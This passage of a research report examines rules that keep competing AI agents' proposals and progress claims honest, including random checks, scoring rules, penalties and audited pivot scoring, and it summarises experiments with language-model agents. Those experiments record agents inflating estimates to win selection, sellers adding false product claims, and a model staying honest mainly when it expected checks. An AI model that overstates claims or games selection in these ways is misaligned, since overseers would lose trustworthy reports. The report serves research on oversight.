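A safer rule is to check the highest claim, adopt that proposal if the claim is true, and fill the other slot by lottery from the remaining nine. A lie can help only by becoming the highest claim, and the overseer always checks that one. The two adopted proposals are worth 103.6 on average. They would be worth 107.3 if the overseer knew every value, and 100 if it filled both slots by lottery. (These are original calculations.)

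Under this rule, a liar fails and also gives up its chance in the lottery, which is more deterrence than is needed to keep proposers honest. The overseer can therefore fill both slots on merit some of the time. Erlanson and Kleiner's best rule does this with two cutoffs. With two slots and one check, a claim above the higher cutoff wins if it is among the top two, while a claim between the cutoffs wins only if it is the highest of all. The overseer checks one of these winners at random and fills any remaining slot by lottery. The lottery keeps weak proposers honest because it gives them the same chance of a slot as lying and escaping the check would.

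This balance depends on proposers not knowing one another's claims. If a weak proposer knew that two rivals had passed the higher cutoff, leaving no slots for the lottery, it would do better to lie. Agents that read each other's proposals before submitting their own, as in the Hunger Game Debate, could work this out. The favored-agent rule doesn't have this weakness, because no proposer would gain by lying even if it knew every other claim.

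*Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) studies the case where proposals arrive one at a time, so the overseer also has to decide how many checks to save for later proposals. The overseer can also replace some checks by requiring evidence. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, show that a simple cutoff is the best rule for choosing between two projects if an agent can hide evidence of their value but can't fabricate it.

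### Checking after adoption

An overseer often learns whether a claim was true only after the work is done. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) considers an overseer who awards one prize and learns the winner's true value afterward. If the winner lied, the overseer can take back a share c of the prize. This share is less than 1 because the winner has already enjoyed part of the prize or because the lie may go unnoticed. For example, if the overseer takes back the whole prize but catches only half of all lies, c is 0.5 on average.

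If the highest claim wins, this penalty isn't enough. A proposer with a poor project has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it makes the highest possible claim and accepts that it may lose part of the prize. Proposers with better projects then have to do the same to compete, and the result is babbling again.

To keep proposers honest, the overseer has to give poor projects some chance of being adopted. The size of that chance depends on how much a proposer would gain from the most tempting lie compared with honesty.

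1. An honest proposer with a poor project wins with some probability p and keeps the whole prize, worth v. Honesty is worth p × v.
2. The highest claimant wins with probability P. If its claim was a lie, it keeps only the share 1 − c. The lie is worth P × (1 − c) × v.
3. Honesty pays if it is worth at least as much as the lie. The value of the prize cancels, which leaves the condition p ≥ (1 − c) × P.

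If a penalty can take back half the prize, even the worst project must win at least half as often as the best.

With many proposers, only this ratio limits the overseer. Its best rule gives every project above some threshold the higher chance and every other project the lower one. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that a shortlist achieves this. The overseer asks each proposer whether its project is above the threshold and shortlists everyone who answers yes. It adds each of the others with a fixed probability, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, it draws from all the proposers.

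Suppose the ten proposers in the running example know their projects' true values, and c is 0.5. The best threshold is then 102.8, and a proposer that admits to being below it has about a 50% chance of joining the shortlist. Each proposer above the threshold wins 14.4% of the time, and each one below it wins 7.2%. The adopted project is worth 102.8 on average, because the best threshold always equals the average value delivered.

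If the overseer knew every value, it could adopt the best of the ten, worth 115.4 on average. The table shows how much of the possible gain over a random choice the shortlist achieves. (All these figures are original calculations from the paper's formulas.)

| Share of the prize a penalty takes back | Average value delivered | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.4 | 3% |
| 50% | 102.8 | 18% |
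| 75% | 105.5 | 36% |
| 90% | 109.0 | 59% |

Adding proposers soon stops helping. When c is 0.5, two proposers reach 102.8, and a thousand would do no better. As the pool grows, each weak proposer's chance of being selected shrinks, and the strongest proposers' chances have to shrink too.

If there are too few proposers for the shortlist to work fully, the best rule sets a minimum and maximum claim and adopts the proposal with the highest claim. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk say their results extend easily to cases where several proposals can be adopted.

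The penalty is harder to apply when proposers have only a noisy estimate of their project's value. In the running example with two slots, more than four in five honest winners would deliver less than they had claimed, because selection favors overestimates. An overseer who penalized every shortfall would mostly punish honest proposers. To avoid this, the overseer would need to apply shrinkage to the claims first, or compare them with the evidence the proposer had at the time.

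### Honest reports without a contest

Far fewer checks are enough when an agent's reward doesn't depend on its rivals. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) imagine students who report their own scores, from 0 to 1, on a home exam, and a teacher who can retest only some of them. The teacher sets a minimum grade g, which any student can have without a check. A student who reports a higher score r is retested with probability (r − g)/r and gets zero if the retest shows the report was false.

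If g is 0.5 and a student reports 0.9, the chance of a retest is 44%, so the student gets 0.9 in 56% of cases and zero otherwise. That averages 0.5, the same grade the student would get by being honest. If the teacher could give a liar −1 instead of zero, a 21% chance of a retest would be enough to remove the gain from lying.

The disadvantage is that the weakest students get better grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues found that, for a typical distribution of SAT scores, retesting 20% of students kept this excess below 5% of the grade on average. They also proved that no other rule can reduce both the excess and the number of checks, as long as honesty is always a best choice, honest students never lose out and penalties are capped.

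An overseer could use a rule like this for progress reports, such as an agent's claim about how many files it reviewed. OverclaimBench showed that one can tell from a log whether such a claim is true. With a minimum grade of 0.5, the overseer would inspect the logs of half the agents that claimed a complete review. An agent that had skipped most of the files would gain nothing on average by claiming to have read them all.

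Meir and colleagues limit the result to cases without competition, so it can't be used to decide who gets a slot. It also assumes perfect checks. If an honest student can do badly on a retest, treating every mismatch as a lie would be unfair. Their simplest rule for noisy checks retests each student with a probability equal to the reported score. This requires far more checking and sometimes produces negative grades.

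### Scoring forecasts

When a claim is a forecast, the overseer can score it against what happens. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its real belief. In a common version, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

Suppose a proposer believes that its project has a 60% chance of success. If it says 60%, the penalty is 0.16 after a success and 0.36 after a failure, or 0.24 on average. Saying 90% would reduce the penalty after a success to 0.01 but raise it after a failure to 0.81, for an average of 0.33. Saying 50% would give an average of 0.25. The proposer's expected penalty is lowest when it reports the probability it believes.

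This no longer works if the forecast also decides who gets a slot, because the value of the slot can outweigh the penalty for exaggerating, as with Zhou and colleagues' penalty for overstated confidence. An agent that says 90% when it believes 60% adds only 0.09 to its expected penalty, while a slot is worth 1.

Scoring can fail even when the forecaster doesn't care which proposal wins, because the overseer sees results only for the proposals it adopts. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a television network that can air only one of two shows and never learns how many viewers the other would have had. If the network always airs the show with the better forecast, the forecaster's score can't depend on what it said about the rejected show. No scoring rule can then give the forecaster a positive reason to be honest about both shows.

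The forecaster may even do better by lying. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm, who first analyzed this problem. Option A has a 50% chance of success, and option B has 25%. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, so scores closer to zero are better. If the forecaster is honest, the overseer adopts A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster says that A has only a 20% chance, the overseer adopts B instead. B's outcome is easier to predict because B usually fails, so the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56, while the overseer's chance of success falls by half.

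In this example the forecaster undersells the best option rather than inflating it. The direction in which a proposer lies can depend on whether scores are positive or negative, which wouldn't matter in ordinary forecasting. Suppose each proposer forecasts only its own project and gets a score only if the overseer adopts it. If every score is a penalty, the proposer does best when its project is rejected, so it has a reason to undersell it. Adding a bonus large enough to make the scores positive gives the proposer a reason to exaggerate instead.

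The problem disappears if the overseer can observe results without adopting anything. In a coding contest, it could run every program on the same tests. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a general version, which scores a recommendation against an outside outcome whether or not the overseer follows the recommendation. Most forecasts of long-term benefit can't be tested this way.

### Occasional random adoption

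Chen and Kash solve the problem by giving every option some chance of adoption and dividing the forecaster's score by the probability of the option the overseer adopted. If the overseer adopts A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%, a forecast about B counts only one time in ten, but with ten times the weight. On average, both forecasts count as much as if the overseer had adopted both options, so the forecaster can no longer gain by making one option more likely to be adopted.

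Occasional random adoption need not lower delivered value much. In the running example with one slot, filling it by lottery in one contest out of twenty would lower the average delivered value by about half a point. But each losing proposal would then have only a 1 in 200 chance of adoption, so the overseer would have to multiply its score by 200, and a single unlucky forecast could outweigh many good ones. (These figures are an original calculation.) Hudson adds that a person may be unwilling to adopt a very bad option at random, and that training an AI system with very small probabilities would take a great deal of data. If a proposal could do serious harm, the overseer shouldn't adopt it just to score a forecast.

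Adopting some proposals at random also keeps their results free of the optimizer's curse, because the overseer didn't choose them for their high claims. If these proposals still fall short of their claims on average, the cause must be overconfidence or inflation.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies this kind of score to software agents that learn from repeated decisions. The agents train on their scores, so no money has to change hands.

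### A share of the result

An overseer who doesn't want to adopt any proposals at random can pay for results instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends one option and forecasts its outcome. They prove that honesty is the expert's best choice only if the payment rule works like giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

A simple version pays the expert the claimed value times the delivered value, minus half the square of the claim. Suppose the best project is worth 10. An expert who recommends it and claims 10 expects 100 − 50 = 50. Claiming 12 would bring 120 − 72 = 48, and claiming 8 would bring 80 − 32 = 48. Recommending a project worth 8 and describing it honestly would bring only 32. The expert does best by recommending the best project and stating its real value. Making a claim is like buying shares at a rising price,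 where the expert stops when the next share costs more than it expects a share to pay.

The expert has a reason to be honest only about the average value. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the overseer can't also reward accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of a particular accident, without giving the expert a reason to recommend predictable projects. A hidden risk would reduce the expert's average payment only if the overseer notices the harm and subtracts it from the delivered value. An accident that appears after the payment, or that harms someone other than the overseer, would not reduce the payment.

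When there are several experts, a selection rule must not let any of them profit if the adopted project goes badly. An overseer therefore couldn't reward a critic for predicting that an adopted project would fail, because the critic might then help a bad project win.

Competing proposers would each need a share in whichever proposal wins, because a proposer with a share only in its own project would still want to displace a better one. Any separate benefit from winning also weakens the rule. If winning is worth 1 point to a proposer and everyone has a 10% share in the result, the proposer gains by displacing any rival whose project is less than 10 points better. In the running example, most rivals are within that margin.

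### Canceling the interest in winning

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers an expert who openly prefers one decision. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall owned by the weather forecaster's relative if the forecaster reports a high enough chance of rain. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster by a proper scoring rule, minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision.

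Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30%, the mayor moves the ceremony at anything above 40%, and the move is worth 0.2 to the forecaster. Under the squared penalty, saying just over 40% adds about 0.01 to the expected penalty but gains 0.2. If the mayor deducts 0.2 whenever the ceremony moves, only the extra penalty remains, and the forecaster does better to say 30%. (The numbers are an original illustration.)

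The forecaster may refuse to take part on those terms. To prevent this, the mayor might have to pay the most that the forecaster could gain from one decision over another. Boutilier therefore advises asking experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the decision maker's.

The mayor also has to know how much the forecaster gains. If the mayor can place each benefit within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The forecaster is most tempted to misreport close to the 40% cutoff, where the mayor loses little by choosing the wrong venue. In the model, everyone sees the weather whatever the mayor decides, so it doesn't solve the problem of unseen outcomes.

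If an AI agent benefits from adoption only through a reward set by its developer, this solution is simple, because subtracting the benefit of adoption just means not rewarding adoption. The developer could reward accurate forecasts instead, but it would then need a way to score the proposals that the overseer rejects.

### Forecasters who compete with each other

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters about every option and score each against the others. With two forecasters, each gets its accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the overseer toward an easily predicted option raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. The overseer acts on the more favorable of the two forecasts for each option.

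In the earlier example, if one forecaster says that A has a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%, the overseer still adopts A. The liar's expected score is −0.92 and the honest forecaster's is −0.69, so the liar loses about 0.22 and the honest forecaster gains the same amount. A forecaster who oversells B by giving it a 90% chance gets B adopted but ends up about 1.2 points behind an honest rival. (These figures are original calculations.) In a toy experiment, Hudson found that training on this score made models more accurate and could remove manipulation that they had already learned.

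This kind of competition needs forecasters who know about every option and have no interest in which one wins, so agents that have each studied only their own plan don't qualify. An overseer would have to assign some agents to write proposals and others to forecast the results. The main proof also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

None of these scores covers an outcome that nobody asked about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that a decision maker who lists the possible outcomes can omit an important one and then choose badly despite an honest forecast. The paper aims to get the expert to choose which outcomes to report, since the expert knows which ones matter. If this works, it would address omitted risks more directly than a score for accuracy alone.

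### What a prize or penalty means for an AI agent

All these rules depend on something the proposer wants and the overseer can give or withhold. For an AI agent, the closest match is reward in training. The agent doesn't have to understand the rule, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

A penalty in training can also be larger than the prize. If checks catch one lie in ten, a penalty of at least ten times the prize removes the average gain from lying. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formula, c then reaches 1, and the selection rule no longer has to give weak proposals any chance of adoption. But checks sometimes mistake an honest error for a lie, so with penalties this large, an agent might learn to undersell good proposals or avoid checkable claims.

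An agent that learns honesty this way may not stay honest if it stops expecting checks. Similarly, the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied mostly kept its promise only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Future slots are a more familiar kind of prize. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk give the example of a development agency that can bar a dishonest contractor from later grants. A subagent that finishes after one task has no later contests to be barred from. The overseer could instead keep a record for each model and trust its claims less if earlier ones proved inflated. This could improve the overseer's choices even if the agents didn't care about the record. The record wouldn't help the overseer choose among ten copies of the same model, because they would all share it.

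The weakest version is a penalty that exists only in the prompt. The agent loses nothing by lying, so the mathematical results don't apply. Describing a penalty may still affect what the agent writes, as the stated payoffs did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but only testing can show whether a particular model responds to a described penalty as it would to a real one.

AI systems do make one assumption easier to satisfy, because a developer can write the lottery and the random checks into ordinary code, which is more dependable than a person's promise to adopt a weak proposal now and then. The agents would still need to believe that the code works as described.

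## Tests of honesty rules on language-model agents

Researchers have tested only a few honesty rules on language models. The one that applies most closely to competing proposals is a payment rule called audited pivot scoring. Zhou and colleagues designed it for their contest, in which six agents compete for two places by reporting how likely their contributions are to be relevant.

### Audited scoring for limited places

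Adding a plain accuracy score to the agents' reward for being selected reduced their average inflation from 0.218 to 0.070. But 51.6% of the agents whose earlier estimates would have left them below the cutoff still reported values high enough to cross it, as the theory predicts.

Audited pivot scoring adds to the accuracy score in five steps.

1. Each agent reports a probability, and the coordinator selects the two agents with the highest reports.
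2. The coordinator deducts from each winner's payoff whatever the place itself was worth to that agent.
3. It also charges each winner for displacing others. The charge is the value that the other agents lose because the winner took part, judging by their own reports.
4. It picks contributions at random to check, including ones that lost. By default, each has a 30% chance of a check, whatever its agent reported.
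5. An agent whose contribution gets checked receives an accuracy score, plus a credit if the contribution won a place and was relevant. The coordinator divides both payments by 0.3, so they average the same as if it had checked everything.

Suppose an agent believes its contribution has a 50% chance of being relevant, but must report just over 60% to displace a rival from a place worth 1. Under a plain accuracy score, the agent gains 1 by exaggerating and loses about 0.01. Deducting the value of the place leaves only the loss of 0.01. With the displacement charge, the agent also loses 0.6 and gains an expected credit of 0.5, so its total loss is about 0.11. (This is an original calculation.) The larger loss matters for agents that calculate imprecisely, because they could easily overlook a loss of 0.01.

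To test the rule, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool didn't point out the best one, and the models chose the final number.

| Payment rule | Average distance from private estimate | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Same winners, in the same order, as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
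| Accuracy score, with the place's value deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules that deducted the value of the place nearly eliminated exaggeration. The simpler one, which follows Boutilier's proposal, reproduced the honest selection more often. But in simulations where the coordinator misjudged the value of a place by 5%, audited pivot scoring reproduced the honest selection 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule.

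Zhou and colleagues didn't test either rule on models without the payoff tool. The results therefore show that models can pick an honest answer from a table of payoffs, but not that they would work out from a description that honesty gives the highest payoff. The payoffs were also just numbers shown to the models, not rewards used in training.

To measure the effect on selection quality, the researchers replaced the models' choices with a program that always picked the report with the highest payoff. In one task, the contributions were web documents, and the final selection was scored for quality from 0 to 1. It scored 0.274 when agents were rewarded only for being selected, 0.328 with the accuracy score added, and 0.452 with audited pivot scoring. Selecting directly on the agents' private estimates scored 0.453. In a second task, six specialist agents competed to have their diagnoses of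 a database fault passed on. The two chosen diagnoses met the test's standard for success in 50.0% of cases when agents were rewarded only for being selected, 62.7% with the accuracy score added, and 90.7% with audited pivot scoring.

Honest reports can still be poor estimates. The private estimates in the web task had an average squared error of 0.414, while an agent that always said 50% would have had an error of 0.25. Letting the agents revise their estimates together cut the error to 0.198, but selection quality fell from 0.453 to 0.364. An overseer that can accept only a limited number of contributions needs estimates that distinguish good ones from bad ones, and lowering the average error doesn't guarantee that.

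Payments vary more when the coordinator checks fewer contributions. At the default rate, the coordinator checks an average of 1.8 of the six contributions, and about 12% of contests get no check (an original calculation). At a 10% rate, more than half of the contests got none, and payments varied 15 times as much as with full checking in the web task and 30 times as much in the database task. The coordinator must also be able to check losing contributions, which is possible for a web document but not for an untried plan.

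### Reputation penalties for sellers

Some overseers never learn whether a claim was true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* studies this problem in a simulated marketplace where language models write product listings. The platform sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a star rating. A better reputation brings more sales. Reputation recovers gradually, but complaints can reduce it:

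loss of reputation = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of buyers who complain, and c sets how severe the penalty is overall. The tolerance band τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints. A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing, while one with a 20% rate is penalized for the 12.5 points above the band. The factor λ is about 3.6, so the same excess brings a penalty 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The larger penalty makes up for buyers checking a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so complaining less often when misled.

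Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. Without the tolerance band they kept 89%, because mistaken complaints damaged their reputations.

The researchers also added a reflection step. In a round after a seller's reputation fell, its model received a short note saying that its score and sales had dropped because of whatever it had last changed. The note didn't mention honesty or identify a false claim. In one version, the lesson stayed in the model's instructions for the rest of the run. Without this memory, sellers went back to making false claims once their reputations recovered.

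The table shows how many of the claims that sellers added were false. The ranges cover four models and, where there was an honesty instruction, six wordings of it.

| Condition | False share of added claims |
|---|---|
| Pressure to win, no honesty instruction | 82–99% |
| Pressure to win, with honesty instruction | 43–93% |
| Pressure to match rivals, no honesty instruction | 65–88% |
| Pressure to match rivals, with honesty instruction | 52–83% |
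| Reputation penalty, with the rule explained in the prompt | about 50% |
| Reputation penalty, with the reflection step | 6–31% |

The first four rows come from single listings and the last two from sellers who revised their listings over several rounds, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. A better comparison is with sellers in the same repeated market whose reputations couldn't fall and who received a generic note at the same moments. Against that baseline, the penalty combined with the reflection step with memory cut the false share by 57 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 62 in Llama 3.3 70B, both open models, and by 17 points in GPT-4.1 mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The penalty with only the generic note had almost no effect.

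Explaining the rule in every prompt also reduced false claims much less than the reflection step did. Under the penalty, 27% to 69% of the written explanations from sellers who were told the rule described correcting a claim that had hurt their sales, but about half of the claims these sellers added were still false. With the reflection step, 62% to 80% of explanations described such a correction, and the sellers mostly removed the false claims.

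The researchers conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest. But the note to sellers also included an instruction that the generic note lacked, "Reverse that specific change this round", so the sellers may simply have obeyed it. A better control would give the same instruction to sellers whose reputations hadn't fallen.

The tolerance band gives a dishonest seller some room to lie. The researchers calculated that a seller exploiting it perfectly would mislead only about 2% of buyers. Models instructed to exploit the band did it poorly. Between 47% and 77% of their added claims were false, and their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

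### Whether models recognize that honesty pays

Rules like these assume that an agent can tell when honesty is its best choice, or learn it from experience. A simple test is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding more than the item is worth to the bidder changes the result only when a rival's bid falls between that value and the bidder's own bid, and then the bidder overpays. Bidding less can lose an item the bidder could have bought for less than its value. A bidder therefore does best by bidding its true value. The displacement charge in audited pivot scoring works in much the same way.

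Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two Llama models. Three copies of the model bid against one another, and the highest valuation among them was 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner did so only once. The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 but averaged about 89, so they look more like imprecision than a strategy. With both models, the copy with the highest valuation won every auction, so an overseer who checked only who won would have missed the difference in bidding.

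Other models' errors don't look like self-serving exaggeration either. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that in second-price auctions, most models that didn't bid their true values bid below them, whereas people tend to bid above them. GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory predicts.

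The way an auction is presented also affects how truthfully models bid. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models with items worth up to $49. In sealed second-price auctions, the models bid $0.50 to $5.30 too little on average. When the price rose in small steps and the models only had to say whether to stay in, the average errors shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20. Laying out the possible outcomes of a bid roughly halved the errors in sealed auctions. Prompts to think about what rivals might do made the models' choices worse overall. More capable models already bid close to truthfully, so this kind of help had little room to improve their bids.

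When the models' bids improved, their stated plans showed no matching improvement in strategic understanding. In the marketplace experiment, by contrast, sellers with the rule in their prompts wrote about correcting themselves but didn't reliably do it. An overseer testing a rule should therefore measure agents' behavior rather than the quality of their explanations.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether models also notice when they would do better by being dishonest. Five agents who knew everyone's preferences ranked five options, such as schools or employers, and a fixed procedure assigned one to each agent. The models were GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

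Under random serial dictatorship, agents choose in a random order and each gets its favorite remaining option, so lying can't help. Agents ranked the options truthfully 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people in earlier experiments. Under deferred acceptance, a school provisionally holds its best applicant and can replace that applicant if a better one applies. Honesty is again the best strategy. In the two settings where the researchers compared agents with people, agents were truthful about 95% of the time and people about 55%.

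The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final immediately. An applicant that honestly lists a popular school first may be rejected there and then find its second choice full. Agents often misreported their preferences under this rule, and many that did got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Agents like these may well find a way to gain by lying if a selection rule allows one.

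The one clear exception to the theory was Gemini's behavior under top trading cycles, which lets applicants trade the priority they hold at different schools. Honesty is also the best strategy under this system, but Gemini was mostly truthful only 70% to 90% of the time. The rules may have been too complicated, or the model may have looked for a strategic advantage that didn't exist. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the options were jobs instead of schools, although the problem was formally the same.

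The models sometimes named a mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning even though the prompt hadn't. Their honesty may therefore come partly from training data that describes these well-known mechanisms. The training data wouldn't cover a newly invented selection rule.

### Naming a safety lead

An overseer can also change the agents' roles instead of their payoffs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In another, they built a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Each task paired a safety goal with a business goal, such as limiting treatment spending, and the agents couldn't fully meet both.

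The researchers tried naming one programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. They also had the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the team's average safety score. That score was the share of sepsis patients caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

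| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead helped a great deal in the sepsis task but hardly at all with the recommender, and its effect varied by model. It added 79 points for Claude Mythos Preview in the sepsis task but made no real difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

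In the sepsis task, teams without a lead tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix harm they found. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted statistically for 84% of the safety gap between teams and single agents. In the recommender task, these differences accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant.

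In a third task, closer to the subject of this report, teams wrote consulting proposals. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics ratings above those of a single agent. But a language model assigned the ratings, and the agents worked together on one proposal. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test competing teams, where an ethics lead that was also a proposer might have a reason to find fault with rivals and overlook risks in its own proposal.

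### Measures an overseer could use now

An overseer can ask agents for their estimates without telling them that the answers will decide who gets selected. This takes no extra computation, and Zhou and colleagues got much lower estimates from a neutral request than from one that rewarded selection. But it works only while the agents don't infer how the overseer will use their answers, and it won't remove a habit of exaggerating learned in training.

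Random checks suit claims about completed work. If each of ten proposals has a 30% chance of being checked, the overseer would check three per contest on average, and fewer than 3% of contests would get no check (an original calculation). In the same study, a score based on random checks cut exaggeration by about two-thirds among models without a payoff table, but about half of the agents below the cutoff still overstated enough to cross it, so an overseer shouldn't count on the threat of a check alone. The checks also add to the overseer's record of how much each model overstates, even if the agents ignore the threat.

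Zhu and colleagues found that a short explanation of why honesty is the best choice under deferred acceptance reduced errors in models' submitted rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. An overseer can add such an explanation with almost no effort if the selection rule makes honesty the best choice, but designing such a rule is much harder.

When the same agents work for several rounds, the overseer can tell an agent that its last change led to a bad result and ask it to reverse the change. The reflection step supports doing this, although it may have worked as an instruction rather than an incentive. This approach requires the overseer to keep the agents running, collect results and tolerate some honest mistakes.

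An overseer could appoint a safety lead with no proposal of its own to look for omitted risks, and give it a written list of safety requirements. The evidence for this comes from cooperative teams and was strong in only some tasks. The overseer would need an extra agent and might have to accept worse results on other goals. In the sepsis task, catching 95% of cases would have meant spending at least $1,445 per patient, above the $1,000 target (an original calculation from the task's figures).

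An overseer should test these measures on the model it plans to use before relying on them, and test again whenever the model changes, because the two Llama models behaved very differently under the same auction rule. Thirty trials are easy to run, but they can't rule out occasional dishonesty. A model that misreports 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all 30.
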